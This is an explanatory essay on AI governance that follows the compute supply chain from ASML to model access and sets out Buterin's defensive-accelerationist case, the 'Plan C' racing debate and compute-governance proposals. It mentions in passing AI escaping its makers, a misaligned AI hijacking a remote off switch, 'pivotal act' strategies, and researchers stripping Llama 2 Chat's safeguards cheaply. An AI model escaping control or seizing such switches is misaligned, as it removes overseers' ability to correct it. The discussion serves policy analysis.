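# The case against chokepoints and trusted intermediaries in AI governance

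## The control points between a chip factory and an AI user

AI governance means deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. Many proposals depend on chokepoints, which are stages that AI development or use must pass through and that only a few actors control, so those actors can stop it or slow it down. A government might require developers to get a licence before they train or release a powerful model. It might restrict the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Or it might let the few companies that own the strongest models choose their customers.

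Supporters of such measures think that nothing else is strong or quick enough. The best-known opposition comes from defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a programme that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in 2023. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to central authorities, and its supporters see every chokepoint as a place where somebody can seize control or the whole system can break.

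The two sides are arguing about a chain of companies that already exists, and following one product along it makes it easier to see. The American company Anthropic sells the public Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

### From the lithography machine to the chip

The chain starts with ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon disc with light-sensitive material and projects a circuit pattern onto it, layer after layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength, and the most advanced chips need EUV light. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, ASML has produced 340 EUV machines, 26 of which it has since decommissioned. It told American officials in 2026 that it knew exactly where each one was. Buyers still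 depend on ASML after the sale, because it monitors the machines online and its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories.

ASML, the Dutch government and the American government can each block the sale of an ASML machine. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirms that sales of EUV machines and many of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines need a licence from the Dutch government. The Economist explains that the United States can also apply its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, under its Foreign Direct Product Rule.

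ASML's customers are chip factories. Most chip designers own no factory and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC took 75% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. These shares cover all contract chips, so they are only a rough guide to the market for the advanced chips that AI needs. TSMC has rivals in the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both brought "2-nanometre" products to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*. But TSMC's share of the whole market rose over the following months, and demand still exceeded supply for both advanced chips and the packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. A manufacturer with more orders than capacity is already turning some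 customers away, even if it does so through prices and delivery dates.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make essentially all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can shift quickly among the three without a new firm entering the market. The market for ordinary memory is more open, and the Chinese maker CXMT's share of it rose from 4% to 10% over the same year, but CXMT does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

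Chip design is another control point, and Nvidia dominates it. Gizmodo puts the combined share of Nvidia's competitors at 10% of the market for AI GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. That figure understates the competition because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which are not GPUs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its in-house chips, called TPUs. The American government can also block sales at this stage and later allow them. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there.

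Buyers who choose an alternative to Nvidia still depend on the same chip factories, however. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, which both design their own chips, but it warned investors that it relies heavily on a handful of mainly East Asian companies for chips and memory (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*).

### From the data centre to the user

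Finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain because its data do not capture every owner. It estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. The broader cloud market, where businesses rent computers for all purposes, is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

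Anthropic is a tenant in these buildings, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that it and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to GPUs. For comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

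Two of these suppliers, Google and SpaceX, also develop frontier models that compete with Claude. Google operates at nearly every stage after the factory, since it designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and rents computers to a rival. A supplier in that position has both the means and a commercial reason to refuse service to a competitor, although it also earns a great deal by providing it. Anthropic has begun to reduce this dependence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company intends to set up its own data centres. It would then depend less on rented ones, but would still have to buy the chips.

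The next control point is the laboratory that trains the model. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute of five leading developers, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error margins are wide enough that Google DeepMind could be ahead of OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A rule that binds only the famous laboratories therefore leaves out a lot of capable hardware, whatever its current use.

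Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. People who use Fable 5.2 never receive them. Their requests go over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs, and only the answers come back. Anthropic can therefore close an account, watch for misuse or change the model without asking anyone. It has also added safeguards that block or limit Fable's work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

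Other developers give up this power entirely by publishing open weights. Anyone can then copy, run and change the model, and nobody can undo the release. Users still need a computer to run the model, so those further up the supply chain keep some control.

### Permission, supply and access

At each of these stages, one party can refuse another. But these refusals are of different kinds, and people arguing about AI policy often conflate three of them.

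One is permission: the law requires an official to agree before a company may act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control, after which, as the law firm Steptoe explained, Anthropic needed a federal licence to offer them to a foreign national. (This was narrower than the licensing that most proposals have in mind, since it concerned who could use a finished model and not whether Anthropic could train one.)

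Control over supply works on goods. Since 2019 American pressure has kept ASML from selling any EUV machine to China, as DutchNews.nl (2026) recounts.

An AI company controls access to its models by choosing its customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use that model, while Fable 5.2, the same underlying model without the riskiest abilities, is on general sale.

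The three kinds of control overlap formally, because the EUV ban also operates through licences, but they differ in what a refused party can still do. A laboratory refused a training licence still has its computers, so the rule stops only those who obey it or fear the penalty. A chipmaker refused an EUV machine gains nothing by ignoring the law, because it still has no machine, though it may eventually find a slower alternative. A customer refused by Anthropic can try a competitor. Access control is the quickest of the three to apply, but it works only while no comparable model is available elsewhere, whether from a less careful company or as open weights.

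One kind can also lead to another. The June order was a permission rule that restricted foreign nationals, but Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. One company can also add its own restrictions to another's. When Amazon's cloud service began offering an earlier version, Mythos Preview, it admitted only organisations on an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

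### Trusting the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper decides who may build, buy or use something at a chokepoint. Examples include the Dutch licensing authority and the people at Anthropic who vet applicants for Mythos. A gatekeeper is often also a trusted intermediary, a body that others must rely on to act well because they cannot check it or go around it. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse, and they have to take the company's word for much of what happens to the data in that time.

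Critics of gatekeepers worry about two different failures. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system, even if the people running it have good motives. If a fire destroyed ASML's assembly halls tomorrow, nobody else could deliver an EUV machine. Replacing the people in charge might cure capture, but it wouldn't reduce the dependence on a single supplier.

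Cryptographers and designers of distributed computer systems have worked on both problems for decades, and their answer is trust minimisation, which means designing a system to work even if its operators are dishonest. In a classic 1982 paper, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied how a group of computers can agree on a plan when some of them may send false information. They proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, a group can withstand *f* dishonest members only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members in total, so tolerating one takes at least four computers. Bitcoin, published in 2008 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, applied the same approach to money. Thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger and check every payment against it, so users don't need to trust a bank, provided that honest participants control most of the computing power.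 Such designs still require trust, but users rely on correct code and on enough of the system being honest, rather than on the good character of one operator.

People who had spent their careers treating the operator as a possible attacker kept this habit when they turned to AI. They saw a licensing agency, or a company with a private list of approved users, as the kind of component a good engineer removes. Their background may explain their position as much as their arguments do. In a 2024 interview with Buterin for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that beneath the technical dispute about whether AI could escape human control, people might really be divided by how much they trust authority. Wiblin attributed his own relative trust to growing up in Australia under a fairly benign government, and Buterin replied that he was from Russia.

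The engineering analogy is incomplete, however. Bitcoin can do without a gatekeeper because any computer can check whether somebody has already spent a coin. No similar computation can establish whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine laboratory or from somebody planning an attack, so Anthropic has people verify life scientists. Trust minimisation developed mainly to protect users from operators, while much of the case for chokepoints is about protecting everybody else from a few of the users.

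### Few hands or many

The dispute then comes down to whether a technology that may be dangerous is safer when few parties control it or when many do.

In the same interview, Buterin gave the case for AI being held by a few and the case for it being held by many. If few hold it, someone can shut it down when necessary, and there are fewer competitors to push one another into taking risks. If many hold it, with an AI for every country and perhaps for every company and person, no one of them can take over the rest. He thought that ordinary political theory clearly favoured many, but doubted that the balance would last. If one AI is twice as capable as another and both double every year, the ratio stays at two to one. But if growth speeds up as capability rises, the leader grows faster and the gap widens each year, until AI is concentrated in a few hands even though nobody chose that outcome.

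The answer also depends on which danger someone thinks of first. People who fear that one careless or malicious user could kill thousands will see each additional person or organisation with access to the technology as a risk, while those who fear a government or company that nobody can remove will see each one as a check. The supply chain is already concentrated, with one firm making the lithography machines and three making the memory. These firms became chokepoints through decades of engineering and competition, not through safety policy. Governments and AI companies now have to decide how far to use that concentration deliberately, while d/acc's supporters would rather build defences that do not depend on it.

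## The defensive-accelerationist case against gatekeepers

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin asked people on social media whether they would rather have one party hold a monopoly on a technology too dangerous to leave unrestricted, or have everyone wait ten years for it. He asked on three platforms, with three different candidates for the monopolist. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay every time, which surprised him, as he reported in *My techno-optimism* (2023).

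Polls like these are poor evidence about the public, since people who follow the creator of Ethereum probably distrust central control more than most. The question also left out the option Buterin favours, letting a technology spread while building protection against it. He worried that the result showed people had stopped noticing the harm delay does. His example was a century of rising life expectancy, in which the gains from food, sanitation and medicine dwarf the dips from the two world wars. He thought a ten-year delay would be terrible, yet his respondents would accept one to avoid trusting a monopolist. He developed d/acc to avoid having to choose between delay and monopoly.

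Ten days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said little about why. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and was supposed to put safety ahead of profit. In comments quoted by Fortune (2023), Buterin called the arrangement well-intentioned, but he thought it had failed because it gave power to a few directors who answered to nobody and wouldn't explain themselves.

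One could also draw the opposite lesson, that perhaps the directors had too little power. They had the legal right to remove Altman, but they lost to employees and investors who could take the work elsewhere. Either way, good intentions and a right to intervene did not make a small group competent or persuade anyone else to trust it.

### The argument in six premises

Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025 with a second essay, *d/acc* (2025). He has never set out his case as a formal argument, but the two essays support this reconstruction:

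1. Some new technologies, above all AI, could kill a great many people or leave humanity permanently powerless.
2. Whoever controls a chokepoint can cause such a disaster, by mistake as well as by malice, and the people who depend on that gatekeeper have little chance to correct it.
3. Rules enforced at a chokepoint fit the technology of the day and work less well as it changes.
4. Governments exempt their own armed forces and the companies close to them, which are among the likeliest to build the most dangerous systems.
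5. People can develop technologies that make protection cheaper than attack, that work whoever is in charge, and that arrive soon enough to matter.
6. Where protection is cheap, power can stay widely spread without ending in catastrophe or in rule by the strongest.

Therefore society should put its main effort into that kind of protection, and should not let its safety depend on a gatekeeper behaving well.

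Most supporters of chokepoints would accept Buterin's first premise but dispute his second, that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples came from Covid. Several major governments had funded gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and he thought such research may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash that he thought might last for decades.

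The first example is only a possibility, because nobody has established where the virus came from. The WHO's mistake is a better illustration, because health authorities around the world looked to it for advice and one wrong judgement could mislead many of them at once. None of the three examples depends on anyone acting maliciously. But Buterin picked cases in which central institutions failed, and they also had successes during Covid. The American government ordered vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and the first people got them within a year of the outbreak. To show that gatekeepers do more harm than good, he would have to count the successes as well as the failures.

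For rules that age badly, his example was SB-1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety measures for models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model). Many critics called the bill a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed with them, because it would have covered only the most powerful models. What bothered him was the use of training cost as the test. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the best of its time, for about $6 million, and with newer models such as OpenAI's o1 more of the cost was moving from training to use. (The $6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, so the contrast is less dramatic than it looks.)

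A legislature could deal with stale thresholds by letting an agency revise them, but then everyone has to trust whoever runs the agency to use that discretion well. Chokepoints in general face this tradeoff. The more tightly a law fixes what a gatekeeper may do, the sooner it goes out of date, while a looser law leaves more to the gatekeeper's character. Buterin tried to avoid the tradeoff by looking for rules that need little revision and little discretion, such as making people liable for the harm they cause.

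He also considered militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expected any safety law to exempt them. The European Union's AI Act does exempt systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. His claim that militaries are the most likely source is harder to check. Commercial companies train today's best-known frontier models, so a law that bound them and exempted militaries would still cover much of the AI that exists now.

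Buterin illustrated protection without a gatekeeper by describing an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has stopped two earlier threats, but this virus gets further. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and open-source instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Filters already clean much of the indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the disease is gone.

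An epidemic shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If filters had cut that number to 2, say, and the careful 60% infected nobody, it would fall to 0.8, and each round of infections would be a fifth smaller than the last. Nobody in the story orders a lockdown, and the failure of any single agency or supplier could not have stopped the response. But the story is hypothetical and assumes that everything arrives on time.

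Several current disputes test these premises. The argument over licensing is partly about whether a gatekeeper would serve the public or the firms it licenses. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is evidence of how much harm a gatekeeper can do unintentionally, and the way governments have treated AI companies is evidence about deliberate abuse and about whom they exempt. Chip export controls have long tested whether a restriction can survive changes in technology. The dispute over open-weight models is largely about whether defences can spread as fast as attacks. Buterin and others have also proposed chokepoints that no party could operate alone. If those work, the conclusion would weaken even if all six premises were true, because a society could have a chokepoint without having to trust a gatekeeper.

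### What the conclusion depends on

Buterin's case for d/acc holds only if protection can become easier than attack, so it is more than the plain opposition to central control that people often take it for. He makes this point in his 2025 essay, where he discusses people who want AI spread as widely as possible and pay little attention to defence. He wrote that they might prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear, but they have no answer to a world in which attacking is easier than defending. Sooner or later somebody in that world causes a catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect everyone from it and never gives up the position.

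If AI makes it far easier to design a plague than to stop one, and no filter or vaccine can close the gap, then by Buterin's own reasoning, giving everyone the technology would lead to disaster or to a ruler taking control. He would have little reason to prefer that to licensing. But if defence turns out to be easy, a licensing agency creates a danger for little benefit.

Buterin also rejects the opposite extreme, a defence that relies on total central control. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to check. He does not want to slow technology in general either. He concedes that restraint can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but he thinks it cannot last because whoever cheats most skilfully gets ahead.

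The defensive approach also depends on having enough time. The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They said that building defences might be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI could be three years off, with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, three years after that. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific way to slow anything down. If liability proved too weak, he wrote, he would support a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. So even the founder of d/acc would accept a chokepoint in some circumstances, though he wants it to bind everyone equally. He called it a stopgap because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

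Sudden progress would be worse for Buterin's programme than fast progress. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case, in which one group makes a single leap, perhaps by discovering nanotechnology or a way to multiply its compute by a hundred. The group could immediately use that leap to find the remaining improvements before anyone else. Defences would help against such a group only if people had installed them beforehand.

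### Andreessen, Verdon and the libertarians

Buterin wrote his first essay partly in response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" of October 2023 argued that markets and technology would make humanity's future much better. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found under the name Beff Jezos, goes further and treats faster technological growth as close to a good in itself. Andreessen and Verdon both oppose AI regulation and warn about a few companies controlling AI, so readers can easily group Buterin with them.

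Fortune noted that Buterin shared Andreessen's view that fear and excessive regulation had held back fields such as biotechnology. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and he doesn't expect companies pursuing profit to choose the right direction. Much of what he wants people to build has no obvious business model. A company can't easily charge for a vaccine after publishing the instructions for making it, which is why a good part of his 2025 essay is about ways to fund public goods. Buterin illustrated the disagreement with three pictures. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. His own picture shows danger behind and both good and bad paths ahead.

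Two cases show the differences between the positions more clearly. When Anthropic decides who may use Mythos 5.2, a strict libertarian has little to object to, because a company is choosing its own customers without state coercion. Buterin, however, also worries about private concentrations of power. If a treaty slowed every large data centre in the world for a year, a libertarian or an e/acc supporter would oppose it on principle, while Buterin might well support it.

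According to a popular theory, AI companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will ban everyone except a few big firms. Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), replied that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also said that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a decent answer to that theory, but it doesn't address Buterin's case, because he shares the worry and thinks that a sincere gatekeeper can still be dangerous.

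He has applied that view to organisations he once supported. In 2021 he donated a huge amount of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, a prominent AI safety group. According to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), he said in March 2026 that he was no longer aligned with the institute because it had moved away from the technical plans it first showed him.

### Plan C

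In the autumn of 2026 the argument turned from governments to the AI laboratories. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Buterin has admired since his teens, published an essay called *Against SURA*, where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted the definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its employees, including safety staff, should resign, and a country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

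Alexander prefers Plan A, which is to work for a worldwide pause. If that fails, Plan C is for companies that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that making AI act on human values is hard and urgent, to stay in the race and try to get ahead. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they stop advancing and use their lead to work on alignment. They release the result shortly before less careful companies would overtake them. They can do this work only for as long as their lead lasts, so a company with no lead would have no time for it.

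Alexander argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, so in many of the futures that go well, a careful company will have carried out Plan C. People should therefore campaign for a pause while preparing for it not to happen. If the most careful companies and employees walk away now, Alexander argued, they ruin the fallback plan, and he thought they might even make a pause less likely.

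### Is it domination by another name?

Buterin replied on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), saying he held none of his views with more than medium confidence. He compared Plan C to a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he found openly domineering. He considered Alexander's tone far wiser and more careful, but said both plans amounted to the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first.

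Buterin thought this looked wrong under either common forecast. If AI turns out to be about as important as the industrial revolution, a small group in one country shouldn't get to decide who shares in it. And if people believe it could destroy the world within three years, it is hard to see why they are building it at full speed. He had made a related complaint in 2025 about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thought this risked combining the faults of a race with those of centralisation.

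Much of the new essay used Alexander's older writing against him. Alexander once called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argued that Plan C abandons this ideal, because chips and secrecy help a reckless laboratory as much as a careful one, and each laboratory can believe it is the careful one. He quoted a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size war, a 2010s dispute over how many transactions the ledger should be able to hold. Both camps in that dispute staked everything on ideals they sincerely held.

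The more practical objection concerns several laboratories adopting Plan C at once. If two laboratories are each sure that they are the safer one, each needs a lead to have time for alignment, but only one can have it. Each therefore has to see the other's progress as a danger to the world. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expected laboratories to start treating a competitor's speed or weaker safeguards as threats, even if all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would also reward secrecy. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he foresaw an arms race that would leave a narrow coalition of executives, policymakers and national authorities in charge. People in other countries would have no legally binding claim to a share of the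 benefits.

Plan C also has a gap that makes the charge of domination harder to dismiss. Buterin's four-step summary ends when the careful companies release their aligned AI, but the careless companies will release theirs soon afterwards unless something prevents it. The first AI might help everyone strengthen their defences, which would look a lot like d/acc, or its owners might use it to stop the other companies. A critic who posts under the name CA23 thinks Anthropic is already following a strategy of this kind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expected it to end with a gamble on a "pivotal act", the AI safety term for one drastic action that settles the outcome for everybody.

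Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes reported that he also suggested physically splitting a model's weights among several jurisdictions. He treated SURA as one of several options for employees with doubts, who could also move to work that is purely for social benefit or leave the field without a public fight.

### Alexander's answer

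Alexander replied within days, and Ben Pace's LessWrong post *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes a long passage of the reply. Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejected the idea that the better side should surrender once bargaining has failed. He would like a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to scrap its own while its enemies kept theirs. Similarly, he thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

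This is a good reply to the claim that the two plans are the same. A laboratory that shared Alexander's preferences would accept a fair offer of a mutual pause, while one bent on domination would refuse, because accepting would mean giving up its chance to dominate. But the two behave alike until somebody makes the offer, and outsiders have to judge them before then, with only a laboratory's word for what it would do.

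A lead also helps defenders, which d/acc's supporters ought to welcome. Defences take time to install, so it helps if someone friendly finds a weakness before an attacker does. In early December 2026, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other large companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), remarked that AI's new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. If everyone had gained the same abilities at the same time, attackers could have struck before the repairs were made. Buterin's programme needs another source for that head start or must do without it.

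The value of the lead depends on its length. CA23 expected Anthropic to have less than a month for alignment work. The gap between closed and open-weight models may be longer, but under Plan C the lead ends as soon as any careless competitor catches up. A month is very little time for a problem that researchers have worked on for years. If racing gains only that much time, the risks on Buterin's list don't seem justified.

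Pace objected to the analogies themselves. In one of his own, the reader is the government of Mexico. Drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, having stopped the cartels, would reward the citizens or arrest them too, and he plainly thought it should arrest them.

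Buterin's and Alexander's analogies differ over where the danger lies. An army's rifles threaten its enemies, so it matters a great deal who holds them, but a superintelligence that escapes its makers threatens everyone, so it hardly matters who built it. The essay *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* lists two beliefs that once let its author dismiss worries like Buterin's: that humans would not control such an AI anyway, and that centralised power is fairly safe. Conversely, the more someone expects alignment to succeed, the more they should care who owns the resulting AI. This strengthens both Alexander's hope that the careful side wins and Buterin's hope that nobody wins outright.

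Mowshowitz had attacked *Against SURA* nearly four weeks before Buterin did, and he worried much more about the AI itself than about who owns it. He wrote that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and needs a very good reason to go on. He granted that a worldwide pause may well fail and that the fallback matters, which he called Alexander's strongest point. But he doubted that resignations and public warnings would ruin the fallback, and expected reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans on balance. He disagrees with Buterin about the lead held by closed American laboratories, however, since Buterin sympathises with the open-weight laboratories trying to reduce it.

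AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had picked the weakest form of a unilateral stop. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposed that one laboratory halt its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The laboratory would lose part of its lead, but the pause would give outsiders evidence of its motives that a promise can't, because a company that only wanted to dominate would have little reason to try it. Alexander's camp might prefer a pledge to pause only if others do, since a company would give up nothing until they agreed. Irving doubted that companies would find such a pledge easier, because keeping it would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which he thought companies rarely do.

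## The case for using chokepoints

AI companies may struggle to tell whether their rivals have really paused. Supporters of chokepoints think governments could get much better evidence, because training a frontier model requires a huge number of specialised chips.

The most thorough version of this argument is Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nineteen people wrote it, including several OpenAI employees and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They disagreed about which controls would be wise, and mainly wanted to explain why compute can be controlled.

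### Why hardware is easier to control than software

An AI model comes from data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a model) and compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, compute is the easiest of these to govern because people can detect it, measure it and deny others access to it, and because very few companies can produce it.

Detection is possible because frontier AI needs so much space and power. Amazon's cloud service had by then announced a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw over 25 megawatts before cooling. Data centres on this scale can cover several football fields and need permits. Someone could hide one underground, probably at much greater cost. The bigger difficulty is that most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are working on.

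Exclusion is simpler, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a cloud company can close a customer's account.

Inspectors can also estimate a data centre's computing capacity by counting its chips and looking up their speed. In 2023 an American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Sastry and colleagues assumed that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at its peak and that training achieves 30% of that. At that rate, the 20,000-chip cluster would need about 195 days to reach the threshold. A regulator who knew the cluster's size could therefore rule out the possibility that it had secretly completed a training run of that scale within a month.

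Chip production is concentrated. For example, only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and newcomers can't catch up quickly because the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can easily make another. Once a researcher publishes a method, nobody can take it back. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are also hard to govern, since free countries rightly limit how far officials may interfere with what people think and whom they meet. Nobody has a good way to measure talent, either.

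Sastry and colleagues gave each ingredient, and the finished model, a rating for all four properties. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
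| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings for the trained model explain the paper's case for applying some rules during development. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but its weights are hard to find once they exist. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy may take only a few dozen. If officials wait until somebody is using a dangerous model, they may have to search for a small group of computers anywhere in the world.

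### What governments could do with that control

Control over compute would help governments to see what developers are doing, to allocate resources among them and to enforce rules.

Governments could learn more by requiring reports. The 2023 executive order required companies to disclose the location and total computing power of their large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More ambitiously, governments could set up an international register of AI chips. Factories would give each chip an identifier and sellers would record every transfer, so auditors could notice when chips went missing. Better information might also make a race less intense. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for the United States to build more missiles.

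Allocation means deciding who gets compute, and when. One of the paper's more drastic ideas is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a pace they thought society could handle. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, they might deliver half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months. Central banks have comparable power over the supply of money. Governments could also use allocation to favour defence, for example by subsidising compute for people who protect computer networks, which d/acc's supporters would presumably welcome.

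For enforcement, the law could require cloud companies to ask for a safety audit before a customer runs a very large job, and to cut off customers who break the rules. Engineers might also limit how fast chips can communicate outside a small group. The chips would still be useful for many purposes, but poor at training giant models. Designs for chips that need permission to run are more speculative.

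### What the authors feared

Sastry and colleagues described many risks that critics could cite. Records of computer use can expose private lives and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them from every leading laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. Hackers, or even a misaligned AI, might take over a remote off switch. Powerful companies could try to use the controls for their own ends. Sastry and colleagues also noted that societies rarely trust policymakers to set the pace of a whole technical field, which a compute reserve would let them do.

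Compute controls would miss some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training on about a hundredth of the compute that GPT-4 needed. A specialised model of that size could be dangerous if misused, and no rule aimed at giant data centres would cover it. Removing a model's safeguards is even cheaper. Researchers did it to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

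To limit the harm, the authors proposed five safeguards:

- Leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone. Only about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip.
- Use technology that protects privacy, ideally so that a regulator learns whether a company complied and nothing else.
- Restrict compute in advance only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
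- Review the thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Write legal protections into the system, such as court review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

The narrow scope removes much of the worry about privacy, because hardly any private person will ever rent $100 million of computing, roughly what 10^26 operations cost at the time. It does less to limit concentrated power, because a gatekeeper who controls one chip in 400,000 still controls the chips that matter most for frontier AI. Court review protects people only in countries where the government obeys the courts.

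### Asking permission first

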